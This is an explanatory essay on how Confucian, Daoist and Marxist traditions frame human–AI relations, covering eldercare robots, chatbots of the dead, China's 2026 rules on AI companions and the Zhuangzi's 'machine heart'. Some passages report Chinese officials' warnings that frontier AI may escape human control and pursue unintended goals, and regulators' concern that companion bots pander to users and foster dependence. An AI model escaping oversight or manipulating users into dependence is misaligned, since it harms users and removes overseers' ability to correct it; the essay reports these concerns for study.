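# Chinese philosophical and cultural framings of human–AI relations

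## The traditions, the speakers and the question

People in China who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often use the vocabulary of much older arguments. Some philosophers ask what Confucian ethics implies for a robot that looks after the elderly. Party theorists apply Marx's account of labour and machinery, and officials call for AI that is "people-centered" and "for good". Each of these is a framing, a set of concepts through which someone poses a question. A framing may change the answer or only the words used to express it. The difference matters most when people judge which dangers from AI are real, how likely they are, and what anyone should do about them. If a Confucian or a Marxist judges these risks differently from an engineer who has read neither Confucius nor Marx, governments negotiating over AI may have a philosophical disagreement to settle. If the judgments match, any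 quarrel between those governments has other causes, such as trade or military rivalry.

### Three traditions

Confucianism goes back to Confucius (551–479 BCE), whose conversations survive in the *Analects*. Confucians use the word *dao*, "the Way", for how human beings ought to live. *Ren*, usually translated "humaneness" or "benevolence", once meant something like the handsome bearing of an aristocrat. In the *Analects* it is a moral excellence open to anyone, and Confucius at one point explains it as caring for others. *Li* are the rites through which people practice *ren*, including funerals and sacrifices to ancestors, but also greetings, everyday manners and court protocol. How *ren* and *li* fit together remains a puzzle, and it becomes a practical one once a machine can perform the outward forms of respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* sets out the puzzle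 through two passages. In one, Confucius accepts a cheap silk cap in place of the traditional linen one, yet still insists on bowing before he climbs the steps to the ruler, because bowing at the top would be presumptuous. Here the form serves the attitude. In the other, he tells his favourite student that to restrain oneself and return to the rites *is* *ren*, at least on the usual translation. The philosopher Chenyang Li compares the rites to a grammar, which is necessary for mastering a language but not sufficient.

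Confucians also understand people through their relationships, so being a particular person's daughter can be part of who someone is. This does not mean that the group simply outranks the individual, and harmony (*he*) does not require agreement. Confucius said that the exemplary person seeks harmony rather than sameness. An earlier thinker, Yan Ying, compared harmony to a soup in which vinegar, sauce, salt and plum balance the strong taste of the fish, and concluded that a ruler needs ministers who disagree with him. Mencius and Xunzi, the two most important Confucians of the following centuries, both held that a minister must speak up when the ruler goes wrong, but neither argued for protecting the minister from the ruler's anger.

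Daoism began more as a way of classifying texts than as a school. The historian Sima Tan, who died in 110 BCE, invented the label for writings that were already a century or two old. The two best known are the *Daodejing*, which tradition credits to a teacher named Laozi, and the *Zhuangzi*; both are compilations by several writers. Daoists use *dao* more broadly than Confucians do. For them it is the process of reality itself, the way things come together and change, and human morality is only a small part of it. *Ziran* means naturalness, or being so of itself. *Wuwei* literally means "non-action", but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Daoist Philosophy* rejects that translation because people who practice *wuwei* do act, but without forcing. The *Daodejing* warns that those who try to do something with the world will ruin both it and themselves. The phrase "machine heart" (*jixin*)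 comes from the *Zhuangzi* and refers to the scheming state of mind that supposedly results from using contrivances. Classical writers attributed both thought and emotion to the heart (*xin*), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind (Heart-Mind) in Chinese Philosophy* explains.

None of this settles how a Daoist would govern. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, China's first emperor cited the *Daodejing*'s advice about filling bellies and emptying minds to justify destroying most of the country's books, even though the text praises leaving things alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laozi* (2001) also warns that "Daoist" and "Confucian" are abstractions for many-sided traditions with fuzzy boundaries.

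Marxism reached China from Europe, and Marxism-Leninism has been the state's official ideology since 1949, as Foreign Affairs' *The World According to Xi Jinping* points out. Its theory of history, historical materialism, starts from a society's mode of production. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Karl Marx’s Theory of History* (2022) defines this as the society's technological powers (the forces of production) and the economic structure through which it uses them (the relations of production), such as who owns the workshops and who works in them for wages. Marx, in *The Preface ‘A Contribution to a Critique of Political Economy’*, held that the mode of production conditions social, political and intellectual life. In the philosopher G. A. Cohen's reconstruction of the theory, productive forces tend to grow, and their level explains a society's economic structure, which in turn explains its laws and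 politics. When the structure begins to hold back further growth, people overthrow it and a more suitable one replaces it. In these terms AI is a new productive force, and a Marxist will want to know early who owns it. Marxists also use "alienation" for the condition in which people's own products come to confront and dominate them.

The theory has well-known weaknesses, and any AI forecast based on it shares them. It holds that technology drives the economic structure, but Marx and Engels also wrote that the bourgeoisie cannot exist without constantly revolutionizing its instruments of production, which seems to reverse that relationship. Cohen replied that capitalism does develop technology, and that this is precisely why capitalism exists. Jon Elster objected that such an explanation attributes to history purposes that nobody holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Marx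 adds the empirical objection that some societies seem to have stagnated for long periods without any revolution.

### The return of tradition beside Marxism

For much of the twentieth century, Chinese Communists saw Confucius as part of what was wrong with China. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, young radicals under orders to destroy the "four olds" attacked temples, monuments, books and people accused of upholding the old ways. *The "Two Integrations" and the (Increasing) Chineseness of Chinese Marxism* (Breslin, 2024) traces Confucius's later rehabilitation. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the leadership looked for new sources of legitimacy and turned to patriotic education, which included teaching about China's past greatness. Hu Jintao, leader from 2002 to 2012, promoted a "harmonious society" and referred openly to Confucian aims. His successor, Xi Jinping,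 formalized the role of tradition in 2021, when he declared that the Party must integrate Marxism with China's "fine traditional culture" as well as with its present conditions. A Party congress elaborated on this the next year.

The argument for merging Marxism with traditional Chinese culture is that they were compatible from the start. Xi (2023), in *Speech at the Meeting on Cultural Inheritance and Development*, reasoned that Marxism finds the essence of man in social relations, that Chinese culture defines people by their relationships with family, country and world, and that both therefore reject the idea of an isolated human being. The resemblance is real but limited, because Marx focused on relations between owners and workers, which he expected workers to abolish, while Confucians want people to cultivate the ties between parents and children and between rulers and ministers. An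 AI policy that calls human beings "relational" could draw on either idea, and the two support different reforms.

Sources differ on whether Marxism or Chinese tradition has the upper hand. In the same speech, Xi kept Marxism as the guiding ideology. Xinhua's official report of a later Politburo study session, *习近平在中共中央政治局第十七次集体学习时强调*, calls Marxism the guiding ideology and Chinese civilization the "root". Breslin nevertheless reads the 2023 speech as putting tradition at least on an equal footing. He also notes that Mao Zedong justified class war as fitting Marxism to Chinese conditions, and that Deng Xiaoping justified abandoning Mao's policies in the same way. Breslin writes that such a method can justify "pretty much anything". So when an official text traces an AI policy to Marx or Confucius, that alone is poor evidence that the policy came from there.

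### Who is speaking

Writers on "the Chinese view of AI" tend to conflate at least five groups. Philosophers at universities and state research academies write mainly for other scholars and can follow an argument to an odd conclusion. Party theorists explain and extend what the leadership has already decided. The scientists who draft ethics codes know how the systems work, but they write in committee, so their texts reflect what all the members could accept. Diplomats choose wording that other governments will sign. Philosophers working abroad, such as Yuk Hui, write for an international readership and are not charged with representing China.

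A sentence from one of these groups is weak evidence of what another believes, partly because official phrases spread between groups. Zlotea (2020), in *Speaking in Formulae*, studied the set expressions that bring traditional culture into current political discourse. Breslin describes academics writing long commentaries on a leader's new concept after its announcement. A hundred articles praising harmony between people and machines might therefore reflect a hundred separate judgments or all follow a single decision in Beijing, and their wording will not show which. An argument with its own premises, or a conclusion that the official phrase did not require, is better evidence of what a writer believes.

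In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, the Party theorist Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, such systems might develop goals that humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. The essay is good evidence of what the Party's leading journal was willing to print in November 2026, but not that Confucian or Marxist scholars share the fear. The warning contains no concept from either tradition and uses the same vocabulary as AI safety researchers anywhere. Elsewhere in the essay, Qing Yuan describes the values of much of humanity in Marxist terms, contrasting Americans and Europeans, who start from the individual, with developing countries,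 which hold individual and public interests in "dialectical unity".

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that researchers at Anthropic, the American AI developer, were warning about. Such preparations are stronger evidence of official concern than slogans are, but they don't show where the concern came from.

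### What a framing would have to change

Two terms from the safety debate recur throughout. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. The Beijing philosopher Zhao Tingyang adds that it would be self-aware, which narrows the definition, since a system might outthink everyone without being aware of itself. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it want, even when it is more capable than they are and they can no longer check its work. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) makes a risk judgment in these terms. Its author thinks that current alignment methods do not work completely, that this failure could end in human extinction, and that countries should jointly restrict AI able to outthink us until the methods catch up. The judgment includes a danger, a view of the odds and a remedy, without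 drawing on Confucius, Laozi or Marx. A Chinese framing matters only if it changes some part of a judgment like this one, or affects whether anyone acts on it.

It might do so by drawing attention to a different danger, not just renaming a familiar one. There must be some case, real or imaginable, where someone using the framing sees harm and someone not using it sees none.

Two people can also fear the same event but disagree about how likely it is. The question is then whether the framing gives a reason to think a danger more or less likely. Such a reason has to concern how machines or people behave. For example, someone who believes that machines cannot have aims of their own will worry less about machines pursuing them, and one can ask whether that belief is true. A fondness for harmony gives no such reason, because wanting machines and people to get along does not make it more likely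 that they will.

People who agree about a danger may still disagree about the remedy, which could be to fix the software, change who owns it, retrain its users or not build it. A framing contributes to a proposed remedy if the proposal follows from the framing's premises and would be hard to reach without them.

The last question is whether the framing requires anyone to give up money, time or power. Qing Yuan concedes, with unusual frankness, that governments broadly agree AI should be people-centered and good but have no basis for recognizing one another's standards for auditing algorithms, moving data across borders or grading risks, and that talks drag on without a decision. Governments agreed easily on the general principles because these required them to give up nothing. The answer also depends heavily on the speaker. A philosopher can answer the other three questions brilliantly without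 binding anyone, and a ministry can impose a demanding rule with no philosophy behind it. It would therefore be a mistake to judge the philosophical merit of an argument or a regulation by whether it has an enforcement clause.

An invented case shows what passing would look like. Suppose a city government announces: "Our water network now corrects itself a thousand times an hour, and the engineers who used to run it are forgetting how. The better it works, the more they forget, so each year without a fault makes a disaster more likely. For one week in every quarter we will switch the system off, work the valves by hand and pay for the water we lose." A Daoist could reach this policy from *wuwei*, since constant correction is a kind of forcing and destroys an ability that would otherwise have maintained itself. The policy treats reliability as a risk, which would never appear in an ordinary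 fault report, and its remedy is to switch the system off regularly rather than improve the software. But an engineer who had never heard of Laozi might write the same rule. Before crediting Daoism, one would want to see the city reason the same way about its schools or its traffic, where engineers had not already made the argument.

Suppose the city instead announces, "Drawing on five thousand years of wisdom and the ideal of harmony between humanity and nature, developers should make AI safe, reliable and controllable." Deleting everything before "developers" would not change the danger, its likelihood, the remedy or what any company has to do. The opening words might still be useful diplomatically or politically, if they persuade a reluctant government to sign or reassure a public that distrusts imported ideas, but they would not affect the judgment of risk.

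## Confucian roles and rites: what a machine can be to a person

Confucian role ethics extends the idea that relationships are part of who someone is. The philosopher Roger Ames, quoted in Seok's *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (2024), describes a person as a "locus of experiences expressed through specific roles and relationships". On this view, a woman who is a daughter, a wife and a teacher has no self apart from such roles that could be good or bad, so she becomes good first of all by becoming a better daughter to her own mother. Not every Confucian goes as far as Ames. *AI and East Asian Philosophical and Religious Traditions* (2024) summarizes the work of Gan Chunsong, who also starts from relationships but thinks that moral consciousness separates human beings from other animals. Ames's view raises the question of which roles a machine can fill, while Gan's raises the question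 of whether anything in it is morally aware.

### Could a program have *ren*?

Before disputing it, Seok sets out an argument, persuasive to many Confucian scholars, that "Confucian AI" is a contradiction in terms. The virtues of *ren*, *li* and *yi* (rightness, or doing what the situation calls for) exist between people, who acquire them by living in particular roles for years. A program is not a person and has no character to improve, and a machine does not become an old woman's son by processing information about her. A machine therefore cannot acquire the virtues, and without them it is not a moral agent as Confucians understand one. The supporting text is a remark in the *Analects* that the exemplary person (*junzi*) is not a vessel, meaning a utensil with a fixed use.

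The most Confucian of these premises, that the virtues exist in relationships, does little to exclude machines. If roles make persons, giving a machine a role might be the first step toward making it a person, and companion apps routinely assign roles to chatbots. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan explains how developers give a chatbot a fixed persona and use its memory of past conversations to keep that persona consistent. A Confucian who wants to say that such a chatbot is only playing the granddaughter needs a reason other than its lack of a role.

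The usual reason for excluding machines from Confucian roles is that they have no inner life. According to *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human*, a paper on emotional AI in health care, these systems can at best simulate emotional interaction because they have neither authentic emotions nor a virtuous character. That may be right, but the paper relies partly on the American philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer could manipulate Chinese characters perfectly without understanding any of them. A utilitarian could use the same premise, so the step that excludes the machine is not especially Confucian. It is also the least settled step, since Seok ends by leaving open whether the Confucian heart-mind might itself be computational.

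The claim that a program has no character fits a robot whose makers wrote its moral rules by hand, like the three laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, better than it fits a language model, which gets most of its dispositions from training on examples and feedback. Years ago, some robot ethicists whom Seok cites proposed something similar, that machines develop a "character" from the bottom up. Training still differs from what Confucians mean by cultivation. A son who has been short with his father notices it, is ashamed, and tries again with the same father the next morning, whereas a company adjusts a model for millions of users at once. Seok complains that ChatGPT and Gemini deal with people in a generic and anonymous way. Memory features reduce this problem, but they do not make a model ashamed of how it has treated someone.

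The remark about vessels is less decisive than its fame suggests. If a vessel is a tool with one use, a general-purpose chatbot is less of a vessel than a dialysis machine or many human specialists. Keith Abney, one of the ethicists Seok quotes, recommended virtue ethics for robots because they perform particular roles in restricted settings, which comes close to treating their being vessels as an advantage. If a vessel is anything that exists to serve someone else's purposes, the saying does exclude today's AI, but because of who controls it, not how it computes.

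Even if the argument showed that a machine is not a moral agent, it would not identify a danger, since harmless objects such as kettles are not moral agents either. The concern arises when people let a machine take the place of a person who is a moral agent.

### Rites instead of rights

Kim and Strudler (2023), as Seok reports, propose assigning robots obligations that go with a role, as the rites do for people. A hospital robot would have duties as a member of the ward, and the nurses would have a proper way of treating it, without anyone first having to decide whether it was a person. Kim and Strudler prefer this to giving robots rights, which some philosophers have considered, because it is "team-encouraging". In their view, rights set two parties against each other, each with claims that the other must respect.

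Confucian practice offers some support for the idea that machines can take part in rites. The rites have always included participants who could not do their share. Families bring infants to ceremonies and set out food for the dead. The *Analects* describes Confucius sacrificing to the spirits as if they were present, which does not require proof that they are. The rites also train the people who perform them, so a child who is polite to a household robot may be learning courtesy.

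Another line of the *Analects* counts against this view. In it, Confucius asks what a person without *ren* has to do with the rites. The infant has a place because of what it will become, and the grandfather because of what he was. A robot has its place because a manufacturer put it there, and the manufacturer can change its "obligations" overnight with an update. The robot then takes part in the rite much as the bell or the altar does, and if it breaches its role, some company should answer for the fault. Talk of the robot's duties could obscure that company's responsibility. The adversarial side of rights is also not always a defect. The early Confucians told ministers to speak up but left them exposed to an angry ruler, and if a machine could ever suffer, a well-defined role alone would leave it similarly exposed to its owner.

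Seok's remaining suggestion is that developers train systems for particular relationships, such as friend or adviser, with the duties that belong to each. A tutor, for instance, should sometimes withhold an answer that a search engine should give at once. This is sensible, though a product manager might specify the same thing without drawing on Confucianism.

### A robot for an aged parent

*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in the north-eastern city of Changchun who has talked to a smart speaker every day for two years. Her daughter gave her the speaker for her birthday. She also taught her mother to use the AI assistant on her phone and stuck a note with the steps in large print to the back of the phone case. A Confucian would be unlikely to object, since the note is itself a small act of filial care.

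In an invented example, a son in Shenzhen buys his widowed mother a robot that lifts her out of bed, washes her, checks her blood sugar and chats with her in the evenings. It has never dropped her. She agreed to it with a clear head, she can switch it off, and her data stay in the flat. The son used to take the train home every month and do these jobs himself, rather badly. Now he checks a green light on his phone, and he has been home once in two years. His mother says she is happy and the robot is better company than he was.

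By the standard of filial duty, the son is failing his mother under this arrangement, even though it is safe, she consents to it, and she isn't lonely. Confucius complained that people in his day called it filial to keep their parents fed, when they also fed their dogs and horses. Without reverence, he asked, what was the difference? The son owes his mother reverence, and a robot cannot show it for him, however gently it washes her. Her consent does not release him either, because parents often tell their children not to bother coming, and a good son understands that he should come anyway.

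This passes one of the tests for a framing that changes a risk judgment, because someone who reasons about duties to parents sees a harm that the inspector does not. It also affects the judgment of likelihood, since a clumsy robot would have brought the son home and a better one makes the neglect more likely. *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human* similarly warns that robot care may weaken relatives' sense of responsibility. Researchers could test this prediction by counting family visits before and after the robot arrives.

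Chinese scholars do not all accept the analysis. *Realization and Limitation of Filial Piety by Robot Nursing* (2023) divides filial piety into supporting, respecting and obeying one's parents, matches these with three levels of robot nursing, and concludes that robots can already basically meet all three requirements and so can act as helpers. In *The Realization and Limitations of "Filial Piety Ethics" in Robotic Caregiving*, Sun and Li (2025) make a similar match, replacing obeying one's parents with pleasing them, but also find problems in practice. The matching works only if filial piety is a set of services that a parent receives. If it is something between a parent and a child, we cannot tell from the quality of the service whether the child has been filial. The word "helper" is still useful because it raises the question of who is being helped. A robot that does the lifting helps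 a son who is in the room, but it is a substitute for a son who is away in Shenzhen.

A more serious objection is that shaming a child for buying a robot can amount to shaming her for lacking the time to visit. Daughters and daughters-in-law have done much of this visiting, and an only child with a job may have two frail parents in another province. The filial analysis can meet the objection only by asking what each child could actually do. *Confucianism and the Ethics of Social Robots in Eldercare* takes a similar position, arguing that the existing arguments for such robots fail on Confucian grounds but that technology can be appropriate in the right circumstances.

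In *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots*, Elder draws on filial piety for guidance on how a robot should treat old people who are racist, who have abused their families, or whom dementia has made aggressive. Confucius told children to remonstrate gently with parents who were doing wrong. A robot that cheerfully agrees with an old man as he curses his nurse therefore doesn't behave as a good son should, even if no one is physically harmed.

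### Chatbots of the dead

At the Ghost Festival in September 2025, families across China burned joss paper for their ancestors and offered them painkillers and Labubu dolls. Other people messaged chatbots that imitate dead relatives and got replies, according to Sixth Tone's *AI 'Ghostbots' Update China's Relationship With the Dead* (2025). The article describes these chatbots as not so different from photographs and other mementoes. Unlike a photograph, however, a chatbot can send messages asking about the user's health.

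Wang (2026), a doctoral student at Tsinghua University who works on Confucian philosophy, finds two main concerns in the Western literature on bots that imitate the dead. The bots may help people grieve or keep them grieving, and they may violate the privacy and dignity of the dead. Western scholars have so far proposed treating the bots as medical devices for prolonged grief or as temporary aids to mourning. Wang thinks "AI resurrection" also challenges family ethics, and credits the philosopher Alexis Elder with noticing its connection to Confucianism.

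In *Conversation from Beyond the Grave* (2019), Elder uses the classical Chinese debate over funerals to decide whether chatbots of the dead are a new kind of memorial or a moral hazard. The debate began with Mozi, an early critic of the Confucians, who thought that lavish burials and long mourning wasted wealth and labour. Xunzi answered that funerals give grief a proper form. He described grave goods, such as a carriage without horses and untuned stringed instruments, that resemble things the dead person used but are unusable. The *Book of Rites* attributes the reason for such goods to Confucius, who said that it would be inhumane to treat the dead as simply dead and unwise to treat them as alive.

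That gives designers a definite test. A chatbot that can only read out a dead man's letters in his voice resembles the carriage without horses. One that remembers yesterday's conversation and promises his widow to talk again tomorrow resembles the carriage with its horses harnessed. The second chatbot may well comfort her more, and he may have agreed to it before he died, so it could do better on a test based on grief symptoms and consent, but it fails the Confucian test. A secular grief counsellor might also object to it, but probably only after seeing that it was harming her.

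The Korean television programme *Meeting You*, broadcast in 2020, shows what a bounded version could look like. Its makers spent nearly a year building an avatar of Nayeon, a girl who had died of leukaemia at seven, so that her mother could meet her in virtual reality. *AI and East Asian Philosophical and Religious Traditions* explains that the programme aims to give closure to people who never said a proper farewell, and interprets it through *jeong*, a Korean idea of deep attachment, rather than through Confucius. Still, the meeting resembled a rite because it had an occasion and an end, unlike an avatar offered by monthly subscription.

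Ancestors also have authority, which mementoes generally lack. In *(Re)animating the ancestors*, Sparrow and Zhang (2025) draw on Confucian, Daoist and Anglo-American ethics to explore how digital emulations might affect the veneration of paternal ancestors. An emulated grandfather who answers questions can also give instructions about a marriage or an inheritance, and whoever runs the software then speaks for him. In *What might Confucius say*, Jecker, Nie and Ho (2026) consider hospitals, where doctors might consult a digital double of a patient who is comatose, dying or recently dead. Someone who believes that relationships make a person who they are would want to know whether the double had learned only the patient's preferences or also how the family members related to one another.

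### Bell's "Confucian Communism"

The political theorist Daniel A. Bell, of the University of Hong Kong, has tried to turn such concerns into advice for designers. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Bell (2026) calls China's present mixture of official Marxism and revived Confucianism "Confucian Communism", though other scholars dispute how far Confucianism represents China at all. Bell argues that both traditions want to free people from material necessity, but that Confucians then seek the good life in humane and harmonious relationships, beginning with the family, while communists seek it in creative work, with machines doing the labour that society needs. He thinks designers should build AI that makes room for both. Bell also finds the two traditions compatible in economic policy. In China Books Review (2026), he calls the government's duty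 to provide for people's material welfare "very much a Confucian idea" and suggests that this helped Marxism to take hold.

The essay discusses three technologies. Bell expects Confucians to welcome self-driving cars because passengers can talk with the people they love, and communists to welcome them because passengers can write or paint. Bell approves of robot caregivers if they give old or disabled people more time with their families or for creative activities such as cooking magnificent meals. But Confucians will worry if people form an illusory attachment to the robot, so Bell suggests making it ugly instead of cute. Bell considers AI teachers a second-best option for places without human teachers, because a good teacher wins students' trust and also eats, drinks and sings with them.

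The ugly robot is the best idea in the essay. It follows from a premise about attachment, and a company that wanted customers to love its product would not think of it. It may not work, though. Chen Xiulan thanks her speaker, which has no face. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum found that people credited ELIZA, a text-only chatbot, with empathy even when he insisted it was a machine. The robot's voice and manners might have to be ugly too, and then the old lady would presumably stop using it.

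Bell's treatment of free time is weaker. A woman who no longer has to drive can chat with her husband or work on her novel, but Bell does not say which ideal should take priority when she cannot do both. She could also spend the journey on her phone. Both halves of the argument assume that people will make good use of the hours that machines save them, and the son in Shenzhen is a reason for a Confucian to doubt this.

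### China's rules on AI companions

Some of this concern has a counterpart in law. On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft regulation on human-like AI services for comment. It issued the final text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and the Measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, but exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching.

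Two provisions come close to role ethics. Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence and damage the users' real relationships. Article 10 forbids them from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact. Article 10 protects the relationship itself, since, taken literally, it would apply to an app designed to replace an adult's friends even if the user were content.

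Xin (2026) contrasts American and Chinese rules in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value embedding and procedural defence"). In Xin's reading, American laws, represented by the New York and California statutes, let users decide how intimate to be with a machine and intervene only against extremes such as suicide. The Chinese draft places the risk within a network of social relationships and tries to protect people presumed to be vulnerable. This contrast is the strongest argument that culture influenced the rules. But when Legal Affairs Reference asked which principles underlie the final version, Xin named transparency, beneficence, privacy, safety and accountability, on which Xin thinks the world already largely agrees.

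The official reasons are no more Confucian. Article 1 lists healthy development, national security, the public interest and lawful rights. CGTN (2026) reported that the regulator's spokesperson mentioned the mental well-being of minors, data security and bias. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors, over a fifth of whom said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. It also cites experts who fear that conflict-free conversation will leave users less able to handle ordinary conversation. These concerns are psychological, and they would support Article 10 without any theory of the person. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, trace the draft to China's earlier campaigns against video-game addiction and to an American lawsuit over a Florida teenager's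 suicide, which Chinese policy specialists often cite. They also note that the draft has much in common with California's law. California requires a reminder to take a break after three hours of continuous use, and China's draft required one after two.

The draft would have required providers to train their systems on data reflecting China's "fine traditional culture". The final version drops this and calls for lawful sources and conformity with socialist core values. The draft also prohibited any service that simulated an elderly user's relatives. As worded, this would have stopped a widow from talking to a bot of her late husband, and the son in Shenzhen from having the robot speak in his voice. The ban may have had more to do with fraud than with filial piety, since the same article dealt with threats to old people's property. The regulators dropped it for elderly users. Article 15 now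 requires only guidance, prominent warnings and prompt help for them, and Article 6 encourages companies to expand into companionship for the elderly. Article 14 now bans virtual relatives for minors instead.

The rules do bind companies. A provider must assess its service before launch, remind users about the time every two hours and let them leave when they ask. If a user seems dependent, the provider must display a notice that they are talking to an AI, though Weizenbaum's experience gives little reason to expect this to work. The authorities can shut down a service for serious violations, but the fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about US$30,000, and only where a violation has endangered someone's life or health and caused harm.

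For griefbots, the regulator published separate draft rules on "digital virtual humans" in April 2026. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) presents the rules as a response to violations of people's rights to their name, image and reputation. This rationale concerns the person being copied and does not address how the living ought to mourn.

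The companion rules place duties on providers, not on the son in Shenzhen. An older statute, the Law on the Protection of the Rights and Interests of the Elderly, does apply to him. Since 2013 it has required family members who live apart from an old person to visit or send greetings often. Chinese law therefore gave him a filial duty well before he could buy a robot.

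## The Zhuangzi's "machine heart" and Daoist non-action

A Confucian objects to the Shenzhen son's robot because of what the son owes his mother. In the twelfth chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, an old man who is alone in his vegetable garden near the Han River, with nobody to care for, objects to a machine because of what it would do to him.

Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets the gardener on the way back from the southern state of Chu. The gardener has dug a passage down to his well and repeatedly carries water up it in a jar to fill his channels. He is working very hard and achieving little. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a wooden lever, heavy at the back and light at the front, that can water a hundred plots in a day with hardly any effort. The gardener looks angry, then laughs, and repeats a saying of his teacher's. In James Legge's translation, which the Chinese Text Project prints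 beside the Chinese, he adds that he knows about the device but "should be ashamed to use it". When he learns whose disciple Zigong is, the gardener tells him that a man who cannot regulate himself has no time to regulate the world, and sends him away. Zigong walks thirty *li*, roughly twelve kilometres, before he recovers.

### From the machine to the machine heart

The teacher says that machines are sure to bring machine affairs, and machine affairs are sure to bring a machine heart (*jixin*). A machine heart spoils a person's pure simplicity. Without that simplicity the spirit is unsettled, and the Dao does not rest in an unsettled spirit.

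Translators disagree about what "machine heart" means. *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* (Krajewska, 2012) explains that *ji* can mean the trigger of a crossbow, whatever sets a thing in motion, an opportunity or a machine. Legge writes of a "scheming mind", while Kristofer Schipper, whose version Krajewska uses, has "hearts like machines". Modern writers who cite the passage switch between these two different meanings.

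The first two links are strong causal claims, since both contain the word *bi*, "necessarily". The first is that someone who installs a well-sweep will begin to organize his work around it, and the second is that someone who works that way will come to think that way. Either could be false. The third link is nearly a definition, since pure simplicity is more or less the absence of scheming. The fourth is another causal claim, although a psychologist would have to interpret "the spirit is unsettled" as something like restlessness to measure it. The last link can't be tested, because it describes what a life in accord with the Way requires, and it will not persuade a reader who has no wish to live such a life.

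The gardener says he would be ashamed to use the well-sweep. He doesn't argue that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, because that kind of weighing is what his teacher warned him about. This makes him hard to argue with. Zigong could offer him a better well-sweep, but it would only produce a bigger result for less effort, which he has already refused.

Graham (1981), in *Chuang-Tzǔ*, thinks it would be pointless to object that the old man's jar is also an invention, because jars and channels have become customary and no longer prompt anyone to weigh prospects. If Graham is right, the danger lies more in new devices than in machinery as such, and a well-sweep that the man's grandfather had used might be harmless. AI products may never become customary, because each new release prompts people to work out again what it could do for them.

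### Difficulties inside the book

Zhuangzi, who lived in the fourth century BCE, probably did not write the story, though its admirers often credit it to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi* attributes most of the first seven chapters, known as the Inner Chapters, to him and identifies at least five authorial voices in the whole book. The gardener's story is in the Outer Chapters. Graham prints it among the "stray ideas" and observes that the book's Daoist writers seldom positively disapprove of technology. The story's anonymity does not weaken its argument, but it is poor evidence that Daoists as a group distrusted machines.

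Modern retellings tend to leave out the end of the episode, in which Zigong goes home and tells Confucius about the gardener. In Legge's version, Confucius dismisses the gardener as making "a pretence" of cultivating the arts of a primitive age. He says the gardener knows the first thing but not what follows from it, and looks after what is inside him but not what is outside, whereas a man of real simplicity could enjoy himself among ordinary people. Graham translates the crucial sentence differently, so that the gardener perceives the oneness of everything and does not know about duality in it. He supports this reading with a plainer parallel in the *Huainanzi*, a work of about 120 BCE. Legge has Confucius ask what he and Zigong would find worth knowing in such arts, while Graham has him ask how the two of them could be adequate to understand them. It is therefore unclear whether the episode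 endorses the gardener or corrects him.

The Zhuangzi also tells stories about craftsmen. In the third chapter, Cook Ding carves an ox for his lord by guiding his blade through the gaps between the joints. Ordinary cooks hack and need a new knife every month, but he has used his for nineteen years and it is still sharp. In Watson's translation, *The Complete Works Of Chuang Tzu*, he tells his lord that he cares about the Way, which goes beyond skill. The Association for Asian Studies' *The Wheelwright and the Butcher* recounts another story, in which Wheelwright Bian tells Duke Huan that the book the duke is reading contains only the dregs of dead men. The duke orders him to explain himself or die. Bian answers that if he chisels too slowly the tool slides, and if he goes too fast it jams. He feels the right pace in his hand and cannot teach it to his son.

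Neither man's tool has given him a machine heart. A defender of the gardener can reply that a knife and a chisel need a trained hand, whereas the well-sweep makes that training unnecessary. The distinction is useful for thinking about AI, since a translator who challenges a program's output line by line uses it much as Ding uses his knife, while one who presses a button and sends off the result uses it like a well-sweep. The gardener, however, does not draw this distinction himself. Not everyone agrees that the book admires skill, either. In *The Unskilled Zhuangzi*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the Inner Chapters criticize skill more than they praise it. Of the well-known skill stories, only Cook Ding's appears in those chapters.

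### Calculating habits and dependence

Lu Jun, a doctoral student at Sichuan University, applies the gardener's chain to AI in *"物物而不物於物"* (2025). The title is the *Zhuangzi*'s phrase for treating things as things without becoming a thing oneself. Lu calls AI the extreme case of a machine affair and argues that it will produce machine hearts if its makers pursue only efficiency and gain. Lu also warns that people who rely on AI in medicine, transport and the courts may lose their critical thinking, independent judgment and even basic abilities.

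The gardener has only the first of these worries; he is not afraid of forgetting how to carry a jar. The second worry, dependence, is easier to support with evidence. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four clinics in Poland who had become used to software that points out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors then worked without it, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the clinics introduced the software. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. This is the kind of loss Lu has in mind, though concern about it does not depend on the *Zhuangzi*.

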